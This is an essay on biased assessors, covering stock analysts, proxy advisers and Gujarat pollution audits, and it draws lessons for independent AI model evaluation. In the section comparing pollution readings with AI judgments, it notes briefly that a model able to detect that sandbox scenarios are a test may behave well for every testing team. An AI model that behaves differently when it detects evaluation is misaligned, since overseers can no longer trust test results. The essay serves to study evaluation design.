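Readers can sometimes learn from which companies analysts choose not to cover. Lee and So (2016), in *Uncovering Expected Returns*, reasoned that analysts with limited time would prefer to cover companies they expected to do well. They compared each company's number of analysts with the number predicted by its size, trading volume and past returns. Companies with unusually many analysts later outperformed those with unusually few by about 0.8 percentage points a month. Analysts' coverage choices evidently contained information that investors had not taken from their reports.

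### Careers and optimism

If optimistic analysts get better jobs, analysts have a reason to be optimistic without being told to. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000, and recorded who moved to a more prestigious firm and who moved to a less prestigious one.

Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were mostly above their peers' average were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own bank had sold, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

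The figures don't prove that employers were rewarding optimism, since confident people may win promotion for reasons unrelated to their forecasts. But confidence alone would not explain why optimism helped analysts' careers more when the employer had sold the shares. The best-known example comes from Merrill Lynch, where the technology analyst Jonathan Cohen relied on valuation models and could not accept the numbers managers gave him. After he left, the bank hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow managers' projections. In 2003 regulators barred Blodget from the industry for life after finding emails in which he disparaged shares he was publicly recommending.

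Career rewards are harder to remove than a payment because they come from many employers. They also change who does the work, because if optimists keep advancing, the most influential posts will eventually go to people whose optimism is sincere.

### Who takes the advice literally

The bias would do little harm if everyone knew that "buy" meant "hold" and "hold" meant "sell". Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007) used the size of trades on the New York Stock Exchange to compare how large and small investors responded to recommendations.

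| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | Did not react | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | Did not react |

Large traders discounted the advice further when the analyst's bank had handled a sale of the company's shares. Small traders took the advice at face value, even though anyone could look up which bank had handled a sale. They may not have known that the conflict of interest mattered, or may have thought it too much trouble to check. In either case, the public information about the conflict protected large traders, who needed protection least.

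*Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) is more reassuring about the market as a whole. It counted pressure to win future banking clients, as well as to please existing ones, as a conflict of interest, and confirmed that analysts with larger conflicts gave more favorable recommendations. But share prices responded as if investors had allowed for the bias, and returns over the following year did not depend on the size of the conflict. Prices mostly reflect the trades of large investors, so small investors can still buy the wrong shares even when prices are about right.

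The conflicts also affected some kinds of statement more than others. According to CXO Advisory's summary of a 2005 draft by Agrawal and Chen, which covered some 3,000 analysts, conflicts had no systematic effect on the accuracy or bias of quarterly earnings forecasts. The company publishes its actual earnings within weeks of such a forecast, whereas people can dispute a recommendation for years.

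### Why competition helped here

The main protection against a timid analyst is having another analyst cover the same company. *Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) measured how well this works by studying 15 brokerage mergers between 1984 and 2005. When two brokerages that cover the same company merge, they usually keep only one of the two analysts.

The companies concerned had about 21 analysts on average, whose forecasts exceeded actual earnings by about 2.8% of the share price. Losing one analyst added roughly 0.13 percentage points to that bias. The increase was 0.78 points for companies with five or fewer analysts, 0.17 for those with six to 20, and close to zero for those with more. Forecasts from analysts at other brokerages also became more optimistic, so the mergers didn't raise the average bias just by removing less optimistic analysts.

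Hong and Kacperczyk's main explanation is that one independent analyst can force the rest to be honest. In October 2007 Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst at the brokerage Oppenheimer, warned that Citigroup's mortgage losses might bankrupt it. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, and after her report others began to publish the same bad news.

If each analyst has a 10% chance of being that independent, a company with five analysts has a 41% chance of facing at least one. Losing one of the five lowers that chance by 6.6 percentage points. Going from 20 analysts to 19 lowers it by only 1.4 points, from 88% to 86%, which fits the finding that an extra analyst matters most where there are few.

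This seems to contradict the evidence that Moody's and S&P became more generous as Fitch grew. The difference is probably that a bond issuer can choose whose opinion counts, so each new agency gives it another chance of a favourable rating. Citigroup could not replace Whitney's report with a more favourable one, so each new analyst was one more person it had to keep happy.

The faster feedback that analysts get could also explain the difference. But if competition worked because of fast feedback, it should have mattered less for long-term growth forecasts, which are hard to check. Instead, losing an analyst had about twice as large an effect on those forecasts, relative to how much they normally vary. This favours the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

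By controlling access to their managers, companies regain some of the issuer's power over analysts. If every analyst relied on managers' help, and managers helped only the friendly ones, a new analyst would be less likely to be independent. Hong and Kacperczyk note that analysts who break bad news tend to come from smaller brokerages with less banking business, which have less to lose.

### What the reforms changed

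The first major American reform was Regulation Fair Disclosure, which took effect in October 2000. Under this rule, a company that gives important information to selected analysts or investors must release it to everyone.

Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy (2010) compared shares recommended by analysts who had attended the same university as a senior manager of the company with other recommended shares. Before Regulation FD restricted US companies from sharing material information selectively, the first group did better by about 9.4% a year. Afterwards, the advantage almost vanished, but it persisted in Britain, which had made no such change. The rule seems to have greatly reduced the value of private tips, and so a company's ability to punish a critical analyst by withholding them.

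But contact still matters. Brown and colleagues ran their survey more than a decade after the rule took effect, and the managers Mayew studied were choosing who could ask questions on calls that anyone could hear. Armando Gomes, Gary Gorton and Leonardo Madureira (2007) found that the rule also hurt small companies, which lost analysts and had to pay more to raise money.

The second reform, the Global Research Analyst Settlement of 2003, dealt with banking fees. Ten large banks paid about $1.4 billion over accusations of biased research, and two more joined in 2004. The settlement's terms included strict barriers between researchers and bankers, standard disclosures and money for independent research, according to Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025).

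Ohad Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that after the settlement and related rules, analysts gave fewer favourable recommendations, and banking ties no longer made a favourable one more likely. But analysts with those ties were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations, and recommendations overall became less informative.

On 5 December 2025, the SEC consented to lifting the settlement's remaining special restrictions (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court has since approved the change. Rule 2241, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) adopted in 2015, still applies across the industry. It bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay.

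The biggest change concerns direct contact between analysts and bankers, which the settlement banned almost entirely unless a lawyer or compliance officer was present. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025), the banks complained that a banker could not even listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers. But an analyst may ask gentler questions if a colleague who wants the company's business is listening.

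Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the SEC, criticised the decision in the *Wall Street Journal*. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, replied that the old restrictions had not worked especially well. In *Time to Move On*, he cites a proposed share sale by Toys "R" Us, for which analysts at several of the settlement's banks had improperly sought business. FINRA fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million over it in 2014. Cook is right that the settlement didn't prevent this, but neither did FINRA's own rules, which already prohibited it. In a statement on Mondo Visione, SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda predicted that dropping the restrictions would lower costs and widen coverage. A year is too short to show whether he is right, or whether bias has returned.

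The settlement and Rule 2241 bind brokerages, not the companies that analysts cover, so a company's managers can still ignore questions from an analyst who tells investors to sell.

From January 2018, EU rules made fund managers pay for research separately instead of receiving it as part of a broker's trading service. Bingxu Fang and colleagues (2020) found that fewer analysts then covered European companies, but that those who remained made more accurate forecasts. Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota (2021) also found less coverage and better research. Fang and colleagues found that the companies losing coverage were those that mattered less to brokers, while Guo and Mota found that they were large companies, for which losing an analyst mattered less.

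Governments decided that making fund managers pay for research separately had reduced coverage too much. Britain let them combine payments for research and trading again from August 2024, and the EU did so from June 2026. The EU's new law also sets standards for research that companies commission and pay for about themselves, much as bond issuers pay for their own ratings.

### What to expect from AI evaluators that need access

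The record of stock analysts suggests several predictions about evaluators that take no fee but rely on a developer's cooperation.

1. Evaluators will leave out bad news more often than they deny it. They will narrow a question, drop a topic or move on to another developer, usually for reasons that sound practical. A public list of the assessments each evaluator began, with the outcome of each, would make this visible.

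2. Unfavourable findings will take longer to appear than favourable ones. Comparing the dates of tests with the dates of publication would show the difference.

3. Developers will offer earlier and wider access to evaluators whose last report was mild, without needing to threaten the others. The terms each evaluator received before and after a harsh report would test this.

4. Evaluators with the most access will be the most accurate on details and still too favourable overall. Counting their errors won't reveal the bias, so a check must ask whether the errors lean in one direction.

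5. Among equally accurate evaluation staff, those with gentler published views will get better jobs, particularly where developers are the main employers.

6. A new evaluator will make the others franker if it can publish without a developer's permission, and the effect will be greatest where there are only a few. One that depends on the developer for entry will add much less.

7. Specialists will learn to read mild criticism as a serious warning, while hospitals, small businesses and most legislators will take it literally. Disclosing the evaluator's ties to the developer will do little to close that gap.

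## What happens when many rely on one adviser? Proxy voting advice

Investors pay for most of the advice they get on how to vote their shares, and proxy advisers can write much of it from public filings. This should protect the advisers from the pressures that distorted credit ratings and analysts' recommendations. But thousands of investors rely on two firms, partly because American rules made doing so legally safe, so one firm's mistake can affect votes at many funds at once.

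### Why funds buy advice on how to vote

Shareholders of a listed company elect its directors and approve its mergers. In the United States, they have also voted on executive pay since 2011. These "say-on-pay" votes are not binding, but a poor result embarrasses the board. Few shareholders attend shareholder meetings. Most vote by proxy, meaning they authorise someone else to cast their votes.

According to *The Big Thumb on the Scale* (2018), institutional investors owned 70% of American public companies' shares and voted 91% of them, while individuals owned 30% and voted 29% of theirs. Institutions therefore cast about 88% of all shareholder votes.

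A fund rarely earns back what it spends on studying each vote. Suppose it owns 0.5% of a company, and $20,000 of research would lead to a decision that makes the company worth $1 million more. The fund's share of the gain is $5,000, and it gets that only if its vote changes the result. Other shareholders get the rest without paying for the research. Stuckey (2013), testifying to Congress for an association of corporate secretaries, concluded that outside a few critical contests voting is "simply not worth the cost". An adviser can study a company once and sell the work to hundreds of funds.

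The law gave investment managers another reason to buy proxy advice. In January 2003 the SEC required managers who vote for clients to adopt policies designed to ensure that they vote in those clients' interest. The SEC was worried about conflicts of interest, such as a manager supporting a company's board in the hope of being hired to run the company's pension plan. It said a manager could show that a vote was free of such a conflict by following a policy set in advance and based on an independent third party's recommendations.

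In 2004 SEC staff wrote two letters about the independence of proxy advisers. In the first, to Egan-Jones, they accepted that an adviser could be independent even if it also sold governance advice to the companies it assessed. In the second, to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), they let investment managers check an adviser's general procedures for handling conflicts instead of looking for a conflict in each case.

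Managers did not have to buy advice, and the letters did not excuse them from every other duty. But a small fund could now pay a modest fee for advice and have a good defense if anyone questioned its votes. According to *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Copland, Larcker and Tayan, 2018), the SEC let institutions meet their voting duty by relying on advisers' guidelines. This defense worked whether or not the advice was accurate, much as a bond's AAA rating could satisfy a rule whether or not the bond was safe.

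In *How Proxy Advisory Services Became So Powerful*, Glassman and Peirce argue that the advisers built their businesses largely on this demand. In *Other People's Votes*, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026) put more weight on the cost of research. ISS had been selling advice since the 1980s and kept its leading position after SEC staff withdrew both letters in 2018, which supports their view. But the 2003 rule stayed in force, so the withdrawal was an imperfect test of how much demand the law had created.

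### ISS, Glass Lewis and the consulting business

Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, hold nearly the whole American market for proxy advice. A draft of *Proxy Advisory Firms* (Malenko and Malenko, 2016) put ISS's share at 61% and that of Glass Lewis, founded in 2003, at 36%. The Justice Department still put their combined share above 90% in August 2026. ISS has more than 1,500 institutional clients, who vote at some 50,000 meetings worldwide, according to *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (2026).

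ISS also sells governance consulting to the companies it assesses. A company can pay one part of ISS to help design a pay plan, and another part will then advise shareholders whether to approve it. ISS keeps the two businesses apart and tells investors they can ask which companies are clients. A company might still suspect that buying the service will help it, and ISS has little reason to correct that impression. Glass Lewis also had a conflict of interest, because it belonged for years to a large Canadian pension fund that invested in companies Glass Lewis assessed.

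Li (2018), in *Outsourcing Corporate Governance*, found that ISS's recommendations became less favourable to management on most types of proposal when Glass Lewis entered the market. An early draft reports that the share of proposals ISS supported fell by about two percentage points in the year after Glass Lewis began covering a company. Li had no list of ISS's consulting clients, so could not test whether ISS had favoured them in particular. The results do suggest that ISS had been more lenient towards managers than it needed to be, and that competition made this harder to sustain.

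As with stock analysts, a rival probably helped because a company cannot stop Glass Lewis from telling investors to vote against its directors.

### How many votes follow the adviser

Votes could match ISS's recommendations simply because investors and ISS dislike the same things. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, used one of ISS's rules to separate influence from agreement. In 2010 and 2011, ISS examined a company's executive pay more closely if its shareholder returns were below the industry median over both one and three years. Companies just below the cut-off differed little from those just above it, except that ISS was more likely to oppose executive pay at the companies below.

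Suppose the share of companies ISS opposed was 12 percentage points higher just below the line than just above it, and average support was three points lower. Each negative recommendation would then have reduced a company's support by about 3/0.12, or 25, points. I invented the inputs, but chose them to give the 25-point effect that Malenko and Shen found.

Most pay proposals won around 90% support, so losing 25 points seldom meant defeat. But it typically took support below 70%, and ISS later made a practice of checking how boards responded when that happened.

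The estimate covers only companies close to one cut-off in the first years of say-on-pay, when investors had little experience of these votes. The advisers' influence over other votes may be smaller. In November 2025 both advisers opposed Elon Musk's new pay package at Tesla, potentially worth about $1 trillion, but shareholders approved it with more than 75% of the vote, including Musk's own shares.

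Many investors also help write the advice they receive. Using data from a major adviser, Hu, Malenko and Zytnick found in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* that about 80% of funds received customised recommendations, which often differed substantially from the standard ones. A fund that tells its adviser to oppose every director who misses too many meetings is using the adviser to apply the fund's own rule. Other funds leave the judgment to the adviser. Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry (2015) estimated that more than a quarter of mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS.

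### Companies that manage to the checklist

If a negative recommendation reduces support by 25 points, a board has good reason to avoid one. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2015) found in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* that before the first compulsory pay votes in 2011, a substantial number of boards changed their pay plans in ways the advisers were known to favour. In a 2012 survey by the Conference Board, Nasdaq and Stanford University, more than 70% of companies reported that advisers' policies had influenced their executive pay.

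Shareholders would want some of this. The advisers objected, for example, to companies paying executives' personal tax bills. But rules written for thousands of companies will suit some of them badly. A small drug company with no sales may have good reason to tie bonuses to clinical trials, even if a standard formula favours shareholder returns.

Larcker and colleagues found that share prices fell slightly, on average, when companies disclosed the changes, so investors apparently thought the new plans were worse. The same three researchers had reported a similar pattern in 2013 for companies that let employees swap worthless stock options for new ones. Investors reacted less favorably to exchanges that followed the advisers' rules, and the companies that made them later had weaker results and lost more staff.

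A board that changes its pay plan may also reveal that it expects a hostile vote, which could lower the share price even if the new plan is better. And when companies changed their plans after a bad vote, share prices did not react. The evidence that companies obey the checklist is therefore much stronger than the evidence that obeying it does harm.

### How good advice can produce worse decisions

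Malenko and Malenko (2019) showed in *Proxy Advisory Firms* that shareholders can make worse collective decisions with an adviser than without one, even if the adviser is honest, has no conflicts of interest, and knows more than any of its clients.

In the model, shareholders vote on a proposal that may raise or lower the company's value. Each can pay for its own research, buy the adviser's recommendation, do both, or do neither. Shareholders that do their own research make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when the votes are counted, while those that follow the adviser all make the same mistake.

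Suppose five funds have equal votes on a proposal. Each would judge it correctly 65% of the time from its own research, independently of the others, while the adviser is right 70% of the time.

| Funds following the adviser | Funds doing their own research | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | Five | 76.5% |
| One | Four | 78.0% |
| Two | Three | 75.2% |
| Three or more | Two or fewer | 70.0% |

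If one of the five funds follows the adviser, the decision improves, because a better-informed opinion is added to four independent ones. The harm starts when a second fund also follows the adviser. Once three do, they form a majority, and the other two funds' research can't affect the result.

The funds can end up in this position even though each acts sensibly. Suppose a correct decision is worth $1 million more to each fund than a wrong one, research costs $40,000, and advice costs $5,000. Without an adviser, all five funds would pay for research. If one fund already follows the adviser, a second saves $35,000 by switching from research to advice. Its switch lowers the chance of a correct decision by 2.8 percentage points, which costs it $28,000, so it gains $7,000 overall. Each of the other four funds also loses $28,000 but saves nothing.

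Research is now worth only about $32,000 to each fund still paying $40,000 for it. If the funds keep adjusting one at a time, the remaining three stop doing research, and one of them buys the advice instead. Three funds end up following the adviser and two vote at random. The chance of a correct decision falls from 76.5% to 70%, and no fund can do better by changing only its own choice.

If five funds all followed the adviser, their vote would be more accurate than one based on their independent research only if the adviser were right more than 76.5% of the time. With eleven funds, the threshold is about 85%. So an adviser can be clearly more accurate than each of its clients but less accurate than their combined independent votes.

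The result depends on what the funds would do without the advice. If research cost $200,000, none of them would do any, and advice would raise the chance of a correct decision from 50% to 70%. The result also depends on the funds' mistakes being fairly independent. If they all read the same misleading filing, five opinions are little more reliable than one. Large fund managers with their own voting teams might do more research if the advisers disappeared, but a small fund with shares in 3,000 companies probably wouldn't.

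Some obvious remedies can backfire in this model. Lower fees help if the advice is very accurate, because a profit-seeking adviser would otherwise price some funds out. If the advice is mediocre, lower fees draw even more funds away from doing their own research. More openness about the adviser's methods can also help or hurt, depending on how good the advice is.

A rule that legally protects funds that follow an adviser may lead some to do less of their own research, but it may also lead funds that would otherwise vote uninformed to buy some information. Malenko and Malenko found that reducing the threat of lawsuits over votes, another suggested reform, can also make voting less informed.

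### What companies and investors say about the advisers

Companies complain about factual errors, rigid policies, ISS's consulting business and, increasingly, politics. Critics argue that the advisers push environmental and diversity goals that have little to do with investors' returns. Some of these complaints have merit. Staff must prepare thousands of reports in a few months each spring, so mistakes are inevitable. But many of the errors companies allege are disagreements about method, such as which competitors ISS should use as a comparison when judging a chief executive's pay.

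Advisers may also have a commercial reason to be contrary. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* models an adviser that earns more by opposing proposals that would otherwise pass easily, because a closer vote gives investors more reason to buy its research. This bias would not depend on payments from companies or a political aim.

Investors and the advisers reply that executives mainly want less scrutiny of their pay and performance. Clients choose their adviser and can switch or ignore its advice. Hu and colleagues accept that investors do too little research but blame the economics of voting. They expect that weakening the advisers would lead investors to defer more to management rather than vote more carefully.

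One way to judge a proposed reform is by whether it treats approval and criticism of a company alike. Requiring advisers to correct factual errors meets this test because the duty applies equally to favorable and critical reports. But a duty that applies only when an adviser disagrees with management makes disagreeing more burdensome.

### The campaign in Washington and the states

In July 2020 the SEC adopted rules that treated proxy advice as "solicitation", the legal term for asking shareholders for their votes. Advisers had to disclose conflicts of interest, share their recommendations with companies no later than with clients, and make clients aware of any reply from the companies. An earlier draft would have let companies see the advice before paying clients did. In July 2022, under a different chairman, the SEC dropped the requirements to share recommendations with companies and make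 clients aware of replies, but kept the requirement to disclose conflicts.

ISS sued over the original policy, and business groups later sued over its 2022 reversal. In 2024 the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that the SEC had not justified the reversal, but the one in Cincinnati upheld it. In July 2025 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that an adviser who gives clients the recommendations they asked for is not soliciting their votes, which removed the legal basis for the 2020 rules. After five years of dispute, the SEC had no settled way to regulate the advisers directly.

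President Trump then took up the companies' cause in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Protecting American Investors from Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors*. He told the SEC to review its rules and guidance on proxy advice and consider rescinding them, and he asked for scrutiny of the two firms under competition law. Florida had sued both firms on antitrust grounds the month before. On 5 August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to challenge the creation of ISS. Gerking, Folio and colleagues (2026) report in *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* that the department cited changes in ISS's business as well as concentration among advisers. The 1987 letter had not addressed consulting for companies.

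These are real concerns about competition and conflicts, even if officials raised them now for political reasons. Texas's law, SB 2337, is harder to defend on the same grounds. An adviser that recommends voting against management must provide a financial analysis or tell clients and the public that its advice is not based solely on shareholders' financial interests. An adviser that supports management without any analysis faces much less legal risk. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked Texas from enforcing the law against ISS and Glass Lewis while their lawsuits continued. Jones Day's *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* (2026) reports that at least thirteen states have proposed or passed legislation on proxy advisers.

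The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued at the start of December 2026, confirms that a manager can agree with a client not to vote at all, to vote only "abstain", or to vote only on certain matters. It also says that managers who hire a proxy adviser should review how it handles conflicts of interest. The SEC had said much of this in 2019, but many managers still treated voting every share as compulsory. Two days after the guidance, the SEC's chairman urged managers to rely less on any single source of advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

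This weakens the legal reason to buy advice, as critics of the 2003 rule wanted. Whether it improves decisions depends on what funds do instead, since not voting saves money but adds no research.

### What is replacing the standard recommendation

In October 2025 Glass Lewis (2025) announced that from 2027 it would stop issuing a single set of recommendations based on its own policy. Clients will choose among several perspectives, one of which may lean towards management, or have Glass Lewis apply their own policies. The company cited better technology and growing differences between American and European investors, and noted that most clients already used custom or specialised policies. But a spokesperson told Reuters that "the whole geopolitical environment is attached to this", according to Mayer Brown's *Glass Lewis Announces End to Benchmark Recommendations* (2025). Governance Intelligence's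 *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027* (2025) reported that ISS had recently started selling research without voting recommendations.

A menu of perspectives should reduce the risk of every client making the same mistake, though clients with different policies will still share any errors in the underlying data. It also gives companies less to attack, because Glass Lewis will no longer have one official opinion. But a fund can choose the perspective that causes it the least trouble. A manager who hopes to win a company's pension business could adopt the one closest to management's views and present that choice as a voting policy.

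Some managers are letting their own investors choose a voting policy. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that Vanguard's voting programme had 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion in its funds by July 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. Investors holding 38% of those assets chose a policy aligned with the company's board, and those holding 28% chose the funds' own policy. These investors may sincerely trust boards, but the figures fit Hu and colleagues' prediction that less reliance on advisers will mean more deference to management.

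Others are turning to AI. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using outside advisers for its American votes and rely on an internal AI tool called Proxy IQ. Glass Lewis merged with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company, in September, according to *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026).

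If AI makes research much cheaper, more funds could afford to form their own view, which is missing from the five-fund example. But the benefit depends on the funds making different mistakes. Ten managers who gave the same filings to the same underlying model might agree almost as closely as ten who subscribed to ISS, and outsiders would find this harder to notice. Hu and colleagues also worry that competition will lead managers to skip human review, because reviewers cost more than the software. They would require some human judgment on votes that need it and have advisers flag proposals that deserve a closer look. Every client would receive the flags by default, since the least attentive investors are the least likely to ask for them.

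### What to expect from an AI evaluator whose verdict satisfies the law

Suppose a law treated one evaluator's approval of an AI model as enough to show that a hospital, insurer or other user had taken proper care. If proxy advice is a good guide, we would expect the following.

1. Users will keep buying verdicts they doubt, because the legal protection is worth having either way. The evaluator's sales will therefore be a poor measure of its accuracy. A better measure would be how many users still pay for the verdict when it has no legal effect.

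2. Organisations that could have tested models themselves will do less of it, and those that depart from the verdict will feel they have more to explain than those that follow it. Counting the independent tests of each model before and after the law would show how much knowledge had been lost.

3. Developers will change their models and documents to fit the evaluator's published criteria, mostly shortly before an assessment. Some of these changes will do nothing for safety, and a few will make it worse.

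4. One or two evaluators will dominate, since each can spread the cost of an assessment across many users. A new rival will make the leader stricter if developers can't choose which of them assesses a model, particularly if the leader also sells developers advice on how to pass.

5. The evaluator's mistakes will reach all its users at once. Even an evaluator that is better than any single user may therefore leave them worse protected as a group than several less accurate ones would.

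6. Developers will campaign against an evaluator that criticises them, and some of their complaints will be right. The proposals to watch for are those that burden only unfavourable verdicts, such as extra justification or a developer's right to sue over criticism.

7. Under enough pressure, the evaluator will publish data without a conclusion, or offer several standards and let users choose. Expert users will lose little. Those who needed someone to interpret the evidence will have to do it themselves, or will pick the standard that lets them carry on as before.

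## Which remedies have worked: assigned auditors, pooled fees and re-checks

Researchers who studied credit ratings and stock analysts had to infer bias from later defaults and share prices. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists could measure auditors' bias directly, because the auditors were reporting factory pollution, which a second person could measure again. The economists also worked with the state's regulator to change the rules for about half the factories, chosen at random. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, which are the best evidence so far on whether assessors become more honest when the party they assess no longer picks and pays them.

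### How factories bought clean audits

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, the plant hires a certified auditor, who visits in three seasons, samples the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. On paper the safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

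Audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and auditors and plants both said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

The researchers checked these auditors' readings by sending engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same spots. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, which suggests that some auditors were writing down a passing number without measuring anything. Across all pollutants, about 29% of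 the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through 2009 and 2010. For 233 of them, the researchers picked an auditor at random and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

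In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. They were still not perfectly honest, since 39% of their readings for airborne particles fell in the suspicious band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Attracting more honest firms does not fully explain the reform's effect, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

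About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants with assigned auditors was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

Honest reports changed behaviour only where the board was ready to act on them. The worst polluters made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. When a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, the board threatened closure or cut off its power over 70% of the time, but it did so less than 10% of the time when the excess was under half the limit.

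Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including what the plants spent on cleaner equipment, and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 the board made random assignment part of its audit rules.

### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the reformed group received all the reforms at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Two other findings suggest which parts mattered, but neither comes from random variation, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the other plants. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants outside the reform, perhaps because they now expected re-checks there too.

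Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, and the earlier calculation for licensed verifiers shows why. A verifier with five equal clients profited from leniency unless the risk of losing its licence exceeded one in five. Suppose the government re-checks a fifth of verdicts, re-checks expose 80% of the lenient verdicts they cover, and a verifier that is exposed always loses its licence. The risk of losing the licence is then only 16%, so leniency is still profitable. With random assignment, a strict verdict loses the verifier no clients, so even a small risk of exposure deters leniency. Assignment alone isn't enough either, because an auditor on a fixed fee could invent readings without visiting the plant, or take a bribe from it.

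Company audits provide some evidence on re-checks alone. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors' work. Its remit includes foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors in countries that admitted the inspectors gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Those clients still chose and paid their auditors, so inspection seems to help even without assigned auditors or pooled fees, though perhaps less than all three remedies would together.

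### How far a pollution reading resembles a judgment about AI

Some AI evaluations can be re-checked, like pollution readings. A second team could rerun Anthropic's sandbox test on Mythos 5.2 and see whether it also got 3.1%. In one respect this would be easier than re-measuring a factory's emissions, because a stored copy of a model doesn't vary from day to day as emissions do.

But the two teams would agree even if the test was misleading. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, so the engineers came unannounced. A model that can detect that the sandbox scenarios are a test may behave well for both teams. Changing who runs the scenarios can't fix that, so the second team would need different ones.

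Broad verdicts are harder to re-check than a pollution reading. Nobody can measure whether Anthropic was right to conclude that it had not missed severe misalignment. A second team can only offer another opinion, and two careful teams may disagree without either being lenient. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then be risky. An evaluator paid to match the second opinion would do best by guessing what most experts would say, and would lose money by reporting a danger that everyone else had missed.

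Random assignment and fixed pay don't have this problem, since they remove a reason for leniency whether or not anyone can measure the truth. But they work better with more participants. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while AI has only a few evaluators able to assess a frontier developer, and a new team may need months to learn how that developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would make sense for AI too, though they would also give the two sides more time to grow close.

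### When the users want leniency

Having someone other than the assessed party choose the assessor helps only if that person or body wants accuracy. American insurers had reason to want lenient ratings, because they had to hold more capital against lower-rated bonds. When rating agencies downgraded mortgage securities in large numbers in 2009, the capital insurers needed to hold against them was set to quadruple.

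The American Council of Life Insurers asked for a different system. It argued that ratings did not distinguish bonds facing a total loss from those facing a small one, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2009). Consumer groups replied that the insurers simply wanted "capital relief". The council told InvestmentNews that it wanted the most accurate rating possible (*Insurance industry's mortgage-backed securities proposal blasted*).

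The National Association of Insurance Commissioners agreed to the change. After considering more than 20 bids, it hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses on securities backed by home loans, and BlackRock later did the same for commercial mortgages. The regulators chose and paid the assessors, and the banks that had issued the securities had no say.

Both firms had their own conflicts of interest, because they traded such bonds and PIMCO belonged to the insurer Allianz. But Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found no sign that either firm exploited its role for its own trading. They also found that the new estimates predicted defaults no better than credit ratings did.

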